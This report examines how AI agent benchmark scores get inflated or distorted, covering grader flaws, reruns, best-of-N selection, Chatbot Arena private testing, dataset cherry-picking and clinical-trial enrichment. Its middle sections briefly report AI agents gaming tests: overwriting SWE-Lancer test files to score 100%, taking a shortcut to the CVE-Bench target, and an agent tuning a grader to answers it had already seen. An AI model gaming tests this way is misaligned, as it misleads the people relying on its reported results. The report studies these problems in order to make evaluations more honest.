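OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), was broader. It examined SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, and the reviewers also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and OpenAI counted 249 as broken based on their reviews. The engineers and the AI-assisted reviewers disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers marked as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. The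 true figure may be higher than either, since the engineers saw only flagged tasks. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

### What reviewers find among the passes

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined passes on SWE-bench Verified, whereas OpenAI's February audit had examined failures. They used language models to write additional tests, including some designed to catch plausible but wrong patches. These tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes a similar check, in which an adversarial auditor wrote tests to distinguish each passing patch from the original fix and overturned 26.8% of the passes.

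Aggarwal and Hu then used a language model to loosen the tests they had flagged as too strict, and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Result | Implied change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Hu | Failed patches on tasks with overly strict tests | 61% passed looser tests | Up by 6.6 to 12 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches | 19.8% failed stricter tests | Down by 14.6 points on average |

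Both teams studied the same benchmark, and each found many errors in the group it examined. A company that commissioned only the first study would conclude that its agent deserved a higher score.

Neither correction is exact. Looser tests also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that seemed sound, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of those they inspected had missed a case related to the reported bug, so they treat their 12 points as an upper limit. Stricter tests can reject good patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a manual check of 77 passing patches that behaved differently from the original fix. The reviewers judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

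Flaws of both kinds are common in other benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass without having the skill being tested, or fail despite having it. In seven, the grader's verdict didn't reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design.

Wang and colleagues used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7%. Removing the problem tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The audit's scoring rubric covers tests that accept wrong answers, but it defines a major issue as one that makes a task unsolvable. A rise was therefore likely, since removing unsolvable tasks can hardly lower a score.

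### Writing the grader

Engineers have a good reason to loosen a grader that rejects correct answers in unexpected words. Loosening it raises the score, but can also make it accept wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues give several examples of graders that are too lenient. KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips on random numbers but never varies the shape of the data, and it overestimates the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, counted one kind of attack as successful if the command "SLEEP" appeared in the database's log, whether or not the database had executed it. This inflated the results by about 33 percentage points.

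Repairs can introduce new errors. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a scoring program for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, that could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. When the researchers repaired their scoring, they introduced a bug that favoured models that tended to choose the first option, and one model got a perfect score. They found the bug only by inspecting the detailed output. A team that wanted a high score might have accepted this one without looking.

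Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues faced many such decisions when they repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). Some proposed repairs merely loosened the check until the symptom went away. The team required each repaired task to accept every solution that satisfies the instructions and still reject invalid ones. In one task, the grader required the agent to leave a database file completely unchanged, which the instructions didn't mention. The team kept the requirement and added it to the instructions.

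The paper reports that accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points after the repairs. That figure probably describes the agents that gained most, because the line fitted to the results of 19 agents implies a gain of about 4.5 points for an agent that had scored 60%. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, so the repairs didn't make the test easier for every agent.

A grader can also become stricter for good reasons. Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, describe a test in which an agent compares prices between city boroughs. A program checks the numbers, and a language model checks that the agent used a valid statistical method. The agent must pass both checks, so it fails if it reaches the right numbers by an invalid method. The shop could also check that a refund was both paid and due.

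### Simulating tools and customers

The shop can't pay out real refunds every time it runs a test. Anthropic's guide concentrates on automated tests that teams can run during development without real users, so someone has to simulate the users and the tools. The simplest simulations make the test easier than real use, because the customer gives the right order number and answers every question, and the payment system never goes down.

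Simulations can also be too harsh. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, no longer worked because the websites had changed. As a result, the agent they tested scored 28 points too low in that section. An engineer whose agent failed 13 tasks this way would soon find out why. Engineers pay less attention to faults that help the agent. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. In CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents kept succeeding at one type of attack. They found that the agents were reaching the target server by a shortcut, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

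Someone also has to choose the time limits. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. Buchanan and colleagues closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, by giving GPT-5.4 more time. A builder whose agent runs out of time has a good argument for a longer limit. Whether a longer limit is fair depends on the use, because a programmer might leave an agent working overnight, while the shop's customer may give up after two minutes. For tasks whose limits were too tight, the team required at least 1.5 times as long as the reference solution needed. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but a fixed rule prevents people from choosing a limit to suit a particular agent.

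Such settings can greatly affect scores. Epoch AI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified improved significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded the supporting software, the test environments and the limit on how much text a model could produce.

### Counting attempts

If the engineers run each case several times to allow for chance, the score depends on how they combine the runs. They can report the average, the share of cases with at least one success, or the share in which every run succeeds. Buchanan and colleagues define pass@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This measure suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the version that works, but a customer usually gets only one attempt.

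Suppose that the shop's agent has a 95% chance of success on each run of an easy case and a 50% chance on each run of a hard one. With the usual mix of 80% easy cases, the results of two runs would be:

- average of the runs: 86%
- at least one success: 0.8 × 99.75% + 0.2 × 75% = 94.8%
- success both times: 0.8 × 90.25% + 0.2 × 25% = 77.2%

Engineers can end up with 94.8% without choosing pass@2. A run fails, someone suspects a network problem and runs the case again, and the second result replaces the first. If they do this for every failure and never for a pass, the agent gets a second chance at every case it fails. Rerunning is harmless if the engineers can confirm the network problem from the logs, without looking at the result.

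### Deciding when to stop and where to set the bar

Testing usually stops because of a deadline or because the latest score looks good enough. Stopping after a good score biases the result upwards. The shop's agent has a 34% chance of passing a single test of 100 random cases. If the engineers draw a fresh 100 after each failed test, its chance of passing within three tests is 71%. They may well change the agent between tests and credit the change for the pass. If the agent had stayed the same, reporting the combined result of all the tests would remove this advantage.

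Reusing the same cases causes another problem. Jackson and Khan warn against the temptation to inspect the test results and make targeted changes to the agent. If the agent fails a case about a lost parcel and an engineer adds an instruction for that case, the agent will pass next time but may be no better with other lost parcels. Engineers improve agents by fixing failures, so they need a separate set of cases for the release decision.

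A team can change the decision without changing the agent's score by moving the bar for approval. It is hard to know what score to require before seeing a result, so teams often set the bar afterwards. Suppose the agent scores 86% and someone points out that the shop's human operators handle only 85% of cases correctly. That comparison is relevant and may justify a lower bar, but nobody would have looked up the operators' figure if the agent had scored 89%. It is also worth comparing the bar with the score of a trivial agent. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing would pass any bar of 38% or lower.

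Li and colleagues interviewed five people who develop AI safety benchmarks, mostly in industry. One was unsure what should follow from a bad score, and thought companies often published such benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on internal tests, user logs, feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Only one of the five regularly updated his published benchmark. The researchers found most participants through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these practices are.

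Internal tests have an advantage because a company can revise them as its users and products change. But every revision is another chance to drop a case or loosen a grader, and outsiders can't check these choices because companies rarely share the tests.

### Test sets written by AI agents

A builder could have an AI agent create the whole test set, since the agent has no launch bonus at stake and hasn't spent months on the product. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) published instructions for coding agents on how to help with product tests. They draw on work with more than 50 companies and warn against automating the tests before looking at the data.

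Agents are not yet good at writing test sets. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to write small substitutes for two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent had up to 16 hours per benchmark and a target of 50 tasks. It could see how seven models had performed on the original benchmark, and had to write tasks and a grader that ranked them in the same order. The researchers then collected new answers from those seven models and from three that the agent had not seen.

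Ten new test sets were compared with the originals on how often they agreed about which of two models was better. The best set for Terminal-Bench agreed with the original on 69% of pairs, and the best for SWE-bench Verified agreed on 62%. Five of the ten agreed on fewer than half. One set ordered 70% of pairs correctly when the agent had seen both models, but only 14% when at least one was new to it.

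Seven of the ten test sets gave models higher scores than the original benchmark did, by up to 34 points on average, and three gave lower scores. Nobody had asked the agents to make any model look good. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, at least seven of the ten sets would give higher scores about 17% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that AI-written tests are too easy. The size of the errors is more worrying, because even the smaller ones could reverse a decision when a score is close to the approval threshold.

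The agents also adjusted their test sets according to the results. One combined three ways of grading, tried seven sets of weights and kept the weights that agreed best with the original ranking. Its agreement on the seven known models rose from 65% to 75% during construction. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues collected fresh answers, the final test set's agreement was only 55%. The agent had tuned the grader to the particular answers it already had. The same process would produce a test that a builder's own product passes if the builder told such an agent to keep revising the test set until the results looked right, and judged the results by whether the product passed.

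## How far can the choice of benchmarks flatter a machine-learning system?

A builder can make a system look better by choosing which benchmarks to report, without removing any test cases. Public benchmarks exist for most things an AI system might do, so a builder who reports results on four may have had a dozen to choose from. The builder also chooses which version of the system to submit. Researchers have worked out how much these choices could raise a system's apparent rank, mostly by deliberately searching for the most flattering selection. The actual gain is harder to measure because outsiders seldom see the results builders leave out.

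### Choosing which datasets to report

Forecasting methods predict the next values in a series, such as a shop's monthly sales. Researchers who introduce a new method usually test it on three to six datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues asked how many methods could rank first if someone chose the datasets after seeing the results. They ran 13 methods, from simple statistical formulas to neural networks, on 13 common datasets (their table lists 14), then ranked the methods by percentage error on different subsets.

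When four datasets were chosen to favor a particular method, 6 of the 13 methods (46%) could rank first and 10 (77%) could rank in the top three. With three datasets, 7 methods (54%) could rank first and 12 (92%) could rank in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, which would fit a fall in the number of possible winners from seven to four. But even with six datasets, 10 methods could still rank in the top three.

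Methods with uneven results gained the most from selective choice of datasets. Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet someone could have presented it as the best method on five datasets. ETS, an older statistical method, ranked near the top on most datasets. The covariance formula predicts that uneven methods gain more, because selection can't change the score of a system that does equally well everywhere. The Informer paper also introduced new datasets, which later papers on long-range forecasting used. There is no sign that the datasets were designed to suit Informer, but the case shows that the people who build a system sometimes supply the test as well.

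The 46% is the share of methods for which at least one flattering selection exists, not the share of published claims that are wrong. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and only someone who had seen all the results could reliably find the most flattering one. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for any choice of a few unrepresentative datasets, whether deliberate or random, but a random choice will flatter a method less often than a deliberate one.

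The share also depends on which systems are compared. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) did a similar exercise with more than 55 language models and SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 possible choices of four tasks. That is only about 11% of the models, perhaps because many were variants of the same design and had similar strengths. The places just below first were much less stable, since the 70 choices produced almost 60 different rankings of the top three.

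Choosing which datasets to report can make even a useless method look good. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues showed this in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), using the archive they maintain, which then held 85 datasets for classifying series such as heartbeats and gestures. They wrote a passage from an imaginary paper about a "new" way of measuring how similar two series are, which was just the standard measure applied after discarding the first quarter of every series. In the passage's results table, which used real numbers, the "new" measure beat the standard one on all 20 datasets, by 2.7 percentage points on average.

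On the full archive, the truncated measure won by at least one point on 19 datasets. On the other 66, it won once by less than a point and otherwise lost or drew. Its losses were also larger than its wins, and on a set of medical images accuracy fell by 23 points. A test on 20 datasets can therefore mislead if the author chose them for their results, even though most readers would probably consider it thorough.

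Dau and colleagues quote papers that used 11, 22 and 48 datasets from the archive without saying why. They complain that an outsider can't tell whether the researchers chose the datasets before or after seeing the results, though they accuse nobody of deceit. Some selections have good reasons. One team, for example, explained that it had used 17 small datasets because its method was slow. For several years the archive gave access only to people who informally promised to test on every dataset, but some of them still reported results for only a subset.

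### Choosing the best of several versions

Builders usually have several candidate versions of a system near the end of development, and it is natural to test them all and release the one with the highest score. That score will be too high on average, even if every version took a fair test.

Suppose that ten versions are equally good and each takes its own random test. Every score is the true value plus some measurement noise, which follows a normal distribution. A single score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above the truth. The chance that all ten scores are below that line is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. So half the time, the best of the ten is more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. To get the average, write φ for the normal density and Φ for the chance of falling below a given value. The expected maximum is

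∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54.

The best of ten equally good systems therefore scores, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above its true pass rate. The shop's agent has a true pass rate of 86%, so with 100 random test cases, one standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Average best score for the shop's agent |
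|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 88% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 92% |

One version has a 34% chance of reaching the shop's 88% bar. With ten versions, the chance that at least one reaches it rises to 98%, whether or not anyone intends this.

This error shrinks as the test grows, unlike the error from leaving out hard cases. With 900 random cases per version, the best of ten would score 87.8% on average instead of 91%. The excess is also smaller if all the versions are tested on the same cases, because they tend to pass and fail the same ones, so their scores differ less.

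If some versions are truly better than others, the version with the highest score tends to be a better system, and only part of its lead comes from noise. That share equals the variance of the noise divided by the total variance of the scores. If noise and real differences contribute equally to the variance, half of the lead will disappear on a new test.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating similar to a chess rating, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that companies could test several unreleased models on the site and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers identified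 private models by asking the unnamed models who had trained them. They counted 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain from testing multiple variants. A summary box in their paper gives a gain of roughly 100 points from ten variants, but the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20. Testing more variants can't lower the expected best score, so the figures can't both come from the same simulation. The larger one is probably left over from an earlier draft. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators object that the 100-point figure depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. The objection is fair, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points,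 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27, and neither spread came from measurements of real variants.

The two sides are much closer on how much luck alone can raise a score. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues calculate 18 points for 50 identical models with as many votes each. Their shortcut overstates the expected maximum, and the exact value for 50 models, 2.25 standard deviations, gives 14 points. A model with a 14-point lead over an equally good rival would appear to win 52% of the time instead of 50%.

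Most of the dispute is about variants that differ in quality. Singh and colleagues count the best variant's whole lead as bias, whereas LMArena replies that any sizeable gain must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help companies find it. The arithmetic mostly supports LMArena. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 6.3, the top scorer of 50 variants will lead the average by about 47 points, and about 43 of those will reflect a real difference in quality.

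But "real" here means real for the people who vote on Chatbot Arena and the prompts they enter. Singh and colleagues cite a count of topics in 33,000 of the site's conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A version that wins these votes may be no better at handling the shop's refunds. The practice can also be unfair to competitors. In another simulation, a company with weaker models overtook a stronger rival because it could submit several variants and the rival could submit only one.

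The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere, to LMArena's live site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly points out that the error bars overlap and that a gap of this size is ordinary noise. But this also means that a company with two tries can gain four places by luck.

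Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Their error bars overlap too. But if these are the usual 95% intervals, two equally good models would differ by at least this much only about 3% of the time, so the higher-scoring version was probably better on this test.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena, and they disclose this in the paper. LMArena is defending its own leaderboard. It says that any company could submit private models, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

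LMArena also argues that the excess shrinks as new votes arrive. If the site pools old and new votes, an excess of 14 points after 3,000 votes would fall to about 9 after another 2,000. LMArena said that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

Private testing gives companies data as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of the site's prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To test the value of such data, they trained three copies of a model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Neither copy with Arena data did better than the copy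 without it on MMLU, a general knowledge test. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. This gain comes from training for the test and would add to any gain from selection.

Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had 27 private models to choose from, but not how much it gained by choosing, because they could not see the final scores of other companies' private models. If the 27 models had been equally good and had received 3,000 votes each, luck would have added about 13 points to the best score.

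### Authors' own tests and neutral comparisons

Another way to measure the effect is to compare what people report about their own methods with what others later find. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined 55 papers, drawn from seven journals, that compared ways of sorting data into categories. Forty-three introduced a new method, and none of these concluded that its method was worse than the existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

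Researchers can reach such results without meaning to mislead anyone or deliberately searching for a dataset on which their method wins. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that researchers look hard for a programming error when their own method does badly but tend to accept a bad result from a competing method. They may also run the competing method with poor settings because they don't know it well. During development, they repeatedly adjust their own method on the same few datasets, until it suits those datasets better than any others.

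Journal publication adds another layer of selection. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that have the same bad idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a good result by luck, and one adjusts the method until it wins. Readers see only the last two teams' papers. This is the best-of-ten effect across a whole field, and it would occur even if each team had chosen its datasets fairly.

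The survey can't show how many of the 43 methods really were better. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem by following the same pairs of methods across papers. It studied methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. When a paper introduced a new method and compared it with an older one, Buchka and colleagues looked for later comparisons of the same two methods by researchers who had invented neither.

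| How Buchka and colleagues counted | New method wins in its authors' own paper | New method wins in later neutral papers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall result per paper | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Each part of a paper separately | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

Ties count as half a win. The new methods still won more often than not when neutral researchers tested them, so the progress was real, but the papers that introduced them had overstated it. Each pair serves as its own control, so the tendency of newer methods to be better can't by itself explain the gap.

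This is some of the most direct evidence on what happens in practice, but it has limits. The person who read the papers knew which ones were neutral and expected the others to be biased. Some methods appear in many comparisons, so Buchka and colleagues could not calculate error bars. They also counted only wins and losses, so a narrow win counts the same as an easy one. The 30-point gap in the first row combines the effects of dataset choice, tuning, programming errors and the journals' preference for winners, so the part due to dataset choice alone is unknown.

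A larger review shows how much freedom authors still have in choosing benchmarks. *The current landscape and emerging challenges of benchmarking single-cell methods* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers 282 papers on software for analysing individual cells, of which 130 only compared existing methods and 152 introduced a new one.

| | Papers that only compare | Papers with a new method |
|---|---|---|
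| Methods compared (median) | 10 | 4 |
| Experimental datasets used (median) | 6 | 5 |
| Explained how they chose the methods | 49% | 32% |
| Tested whether results were stable | 36% | 24% |
| Discussed trade-offs between methods | 50% | 18% |

The two groups used similar numbers of datasets but differed more in the competing methods they tested. A new method was typically compared with only a few others, and two-thirds of the papers didn't explain the choice. Cao and colleagues don't report how often authors' own methods won, so their review can't confirm the gap that Buchka and colleagues found.

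Neutral authors also make choices that affect the result. Cao and colleagues looked at ten neutral comparisons of software that identifies cell types and found 80 different measures of performance, only three of which appeared in more than one paper. Not all such papers are fully neutral, either. Sonrel, Luetge and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analysis of (single-cell method) benchmarks reveals the need for extensibility and interoperability*, judged the authors completely independent of the methods they tested in just over 60% of 62 comparisons. Boulesteix and colleagues say that a neutral study needs independent authors, must have the comparison as its main purpose, and must use methods, datasets and measures that were chosen rationally, ideally by sampling datasets from the field of interest.

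### What influence over a benchmark is worth

So far the builder has chosen among existing benchmarks, but a large company may be able to influence what goes into a new one. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this as a form of market power. Each item j in a benchmark has a weight

ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λ ℓ aⱼ,

where ωⱼ⁰ is the weight it would have had anyway, ℓ is the effort the firm puts into influencing the benchmark, and λ measures how open the designers are to influence. The term aⱼ shows whether the item suits the firm's system. The firm earns a reward that rises with its score and pays a cost that rises with its effort. It keeps pushing until a little more influence would cost more than it brings in. Firms therefore try harder when more money or reputation depends on the score, and when the designers are easier to influence.

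Choosing a benchmark's items is a special case of weighting them, in which each weight is either one or zero. A firm can make its system look better without altering any scores if it can help decide which skills the benchmark covers, which failures it leaves out and when to retire items that have become inconvenient.

When a test has a pass mark, a vendor is rewarded only for reaching it. A vendor whose agent would score 86% on a fair test can win the shop's contract by getting a few hard cases removed, while a vendor whose agent would score 97% gains nothing from doing so. The incentive to remove hard cases should therefore be strongest when an agent would score just below the pass mark.

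Esposito and Zhang add that an honest benchmark benefits many people who don't pay for it, such as regulators and buyers. A private producer gets only part of that benefit, so it will invest too little in keeping the benchmark valid. As a result, firms with a stake in the results face less competition from independent tests.

All of this is theoretical, and the main conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that firms profit from higher scores and can influence the items. Esposito and Zhang have data on what experts earn for difficult evaluation work, but not on how often firms influence benchmarks or how much scores change when they do. The model also covers only deliberate effort, so it leaves out engineers who sincerely think that the items their system fails are unfair.

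### Rankings that survived a new test

The best-known evidence that benchmark results can be trusted comes from image recognition. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared their models on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so many people suspected that the models had become specialised to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs following the original procedure and retested the published models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same.

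"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports results on three versions of a new ImageNet test set, which differed in how readily people agreed that a photograph matched its label. Average accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test set for the version most like it, about 3 points lower for a version with clearer photographs, and about 2 points higher for the version with the clearest. This seemingly technical choice therefore changed the average score by about 14 points but hardly affected the models' ranking.

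A later paper, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), showed that random error in people's judgements had made the new photographs harder than Recht and colleagues intended. Correcting for this error left only about 3.6 points of the paper's estimated 11.7-point drop unexplained.

A stable ranking helps the shop only if it wants to know which of several agents is best. It doesn't show whether one agent reaches 88%, because the score can change by more than ten points when someone rebuilds the test.

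The result also doesn't contradict the forecasting study. Every ImageNet model was tested on the same photographs, and no competitor had picked them to suit its own model. Roque and colleagues instead evaluated each method on the datasets that favoured it. Rankings are much more reliable when all competitors have to use the same test than when each chooses what to report.

Other checks of shared tests gave similar results at first. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign that entrants had tailored their entries to the part of the test data on which they could see their scores. The organisers keep another part for the final ranking.

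Language models brought a new difficulty, because their training data may include the test questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Those models are now obsolete, but the uneven losses matter to any buyer who compares vendors, because a shared test ranks competitors fairly only if it inflates their scores about equally.

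## What do clinical trials show about selecting who is tested?

A drug company that runs a trial of its own drug also decides which patients can take part. It may choose patients the drug is likely to help, and regulators often accept this if the company discloses it. But most drug trials have a control group, which agent tests lack, and this changes how selection affects the result.

### Three kinds of enrichment

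Choosing patients this way is called enrichment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, advises companies on it in *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019). The guidance defines enrichment as the planned use of any patient characteristic to select a group in which a trial is more likely to detect a drug's effect, if there is one.

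Some enrichment reduces differences between patients that have nothing to do with the drug. A company might leave out people whose blood pressure varies a lot between visits, who improve on a placebo, or who are likely to forget their pills. In blood pressure studies in the 1960s and 1970s, researchers put riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce, into placebo tablets and admitted only patients whose urine fluoresced at two visits in a row. The FDA warns that such methods can leave too little information about old people and patients with several illnesses.

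Prognostic enrichment means choosing patients at higher risk. If a drug halves the death rate, it may cut deaths from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group but only from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk group. The high-risk trial needs far fewer patients to detect the same relative effect. The heart drug enalapril showed a survival benefit in a trial of just 253 people with very severe heart failure. Within six months, 44% of the placebo group had died. Later trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 people. An evaluator who filled a test set with hard cases would be doing something similar and would lower the agent's score.

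Predictive enrichment is closer to favourable selection, because the company picks patients who are more likely to respond. The cancer drug trastuzumab attacks the protein HER2, which about a quarter of breast cancers produce in excess. The drug added about five months of life for women with these cancers whose disease had spread. The FDA estimates that a trial enrolling women with advanced breast cancer regardless of their HER2 levels would have shown a gain of less than two months.

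That trial would also have needed many more patients. If a drug works in only a quarter of patients, its average effect across all of them is a quarter of its effect in those it helps. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so an unselected trial needs 16 times as many people as one that enrolls only the patients the drug helps.

### What happens in a run-in period

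Companies often find suitable patients with a run-in, a practice period before the trial begins. Rees, Mott and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized controlled trials*, describe one from a study of whether calcium and vitamin D stop growths in the bowel from coming back. Of the 2,813 people who enrolled, 240 had to leave for reasons beyond their control, such as abnormal blood tests. The other 2,573 took tablets for about three months without knowing that these were all placebos (or all calcium, for women who had chosen to take it).

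Staff then phoned to ask how many tablets were left and, with rare exceptions, excluded anyone who had taken fewer than 80%. The study lost 314 people (12%) at this stage, two-thirds for taking too few tablets and the rest because they withdrew or stopped cooperating. The researchers then randomly assigned the remaining 2,259 people to treatments.

The odds of failing the run-in were nearly three times as high for men who had not finished high school as for men who had been to college. The odds varied even more between study centres. At one of the 11 centres 2% of men failed, and at another 24%. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics still left an eightfold difference in the odds. Rees and colleagues could not tell whether the staff worked differently or the men differed in some unmeasured way. Either way, a written rule with a clear threshold evidently didn't ensure that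 every centre excluded a similar share of people.

There is a good argument for using run-ins to screen out people who would drop out of the main trial. *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* describes ASCEND, a study conducted by post, in which more than 40% of eligible people who began the run-in never reached the main trial. Most of them were unwilling to continue or didn't return their questionnaires. If 40% of participants in a trial stop taking a drug and get no benefit from it, the average effect falls to 60% of its full size, and the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people to detect it.

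In some run-ins, everyone takes the real drug. Two large trials of carvedilol, a heart failure drug, excluded people who couldn't tolerate it during the run-in, some of whom died. The FDA accepts that the drug benefited the patients who stayed, but says the trials made it seem better tolerated than it would be among people just starting it. An engineer would do much the same by giving an agent a practice run, removing the cases on which it crashed and testing it on the rest.

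### How much do run-ins change the result?

The cleanest evidence comes from a trial of the cholesterol drug lovastatin that Rees and colleagues cite. Researchers identified participants who would have failed a run-in but kept them in the trial. These people's cholesterol fell 17.8% less than other participants', and keeping them lowered the drug's measured effectiveness by 5.2%. The two figures are consistent if about 29% of participants would have failed, since 29% of 17.8% is 5.2%.

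A drug that only has to beat a placebo can usually still do so with 5% less effect, but a 5% lower score could put an agent below a fixed bar. Suppose the shop's agent had a pass rate 17.8% lower on 29% of its tasks than on the others. Leaving out those tasks would raise its score from 86% to almost 91%, above the 88% bar.

Two trials of aspirin seem to show a much larger effect. One, in American doctors, had a run-in and found that aspirin reduced heart attacks by 44%. The other, in British doctors, had no run-in and found a reduction of 3%, which was not statistically significant. Adherence was also higher in the American trial, at 90% compared with 70%.

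Adherence can explain only a small part of this gap. If aspirin helps only those who take it, a 44% reduction at 90% adherence implies a reduction of about 49% at full adherence and about 34% at 70% adherence, not 3%. The trials also differed in dose and comparison group. The Americans took aspirin every other day and were compared with a placebo group, while the British took a larger dose daily and were compared with a group told to avoid aspirin. The British trial was about a quarter of the size, so its estimate was much less precise. We can't tell from these two results how much of the gap the run-in caused.

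Comparing many trials is more informative. *Effect of a Run-In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2022) looked at trials of blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar drugs, and matched those with a run-in to similar trials without one. *Run-in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* (Hulshof, Zuidema and colleagues, 2019) compared 29 trials with a run-in to six without. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

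| Result | Trials with a run-in | Trials without |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks, strokes and similar events, relative to the control group (Murphy and colleagues) | 0.83 (0.80 to 0.87) | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.91) |
| Reduction in dementia symptoms, in standard deviations (Hulshof and colleagues) | 0.17 (0.11 to 0.23) | 0.14 (−0.05 to 0.33) |
| Odds of sleepiness, relative to placebo (Hulshof and colleagues) | 2.8 (2.3 to 3.5) | 3.5 (1.2 to 10.7) |

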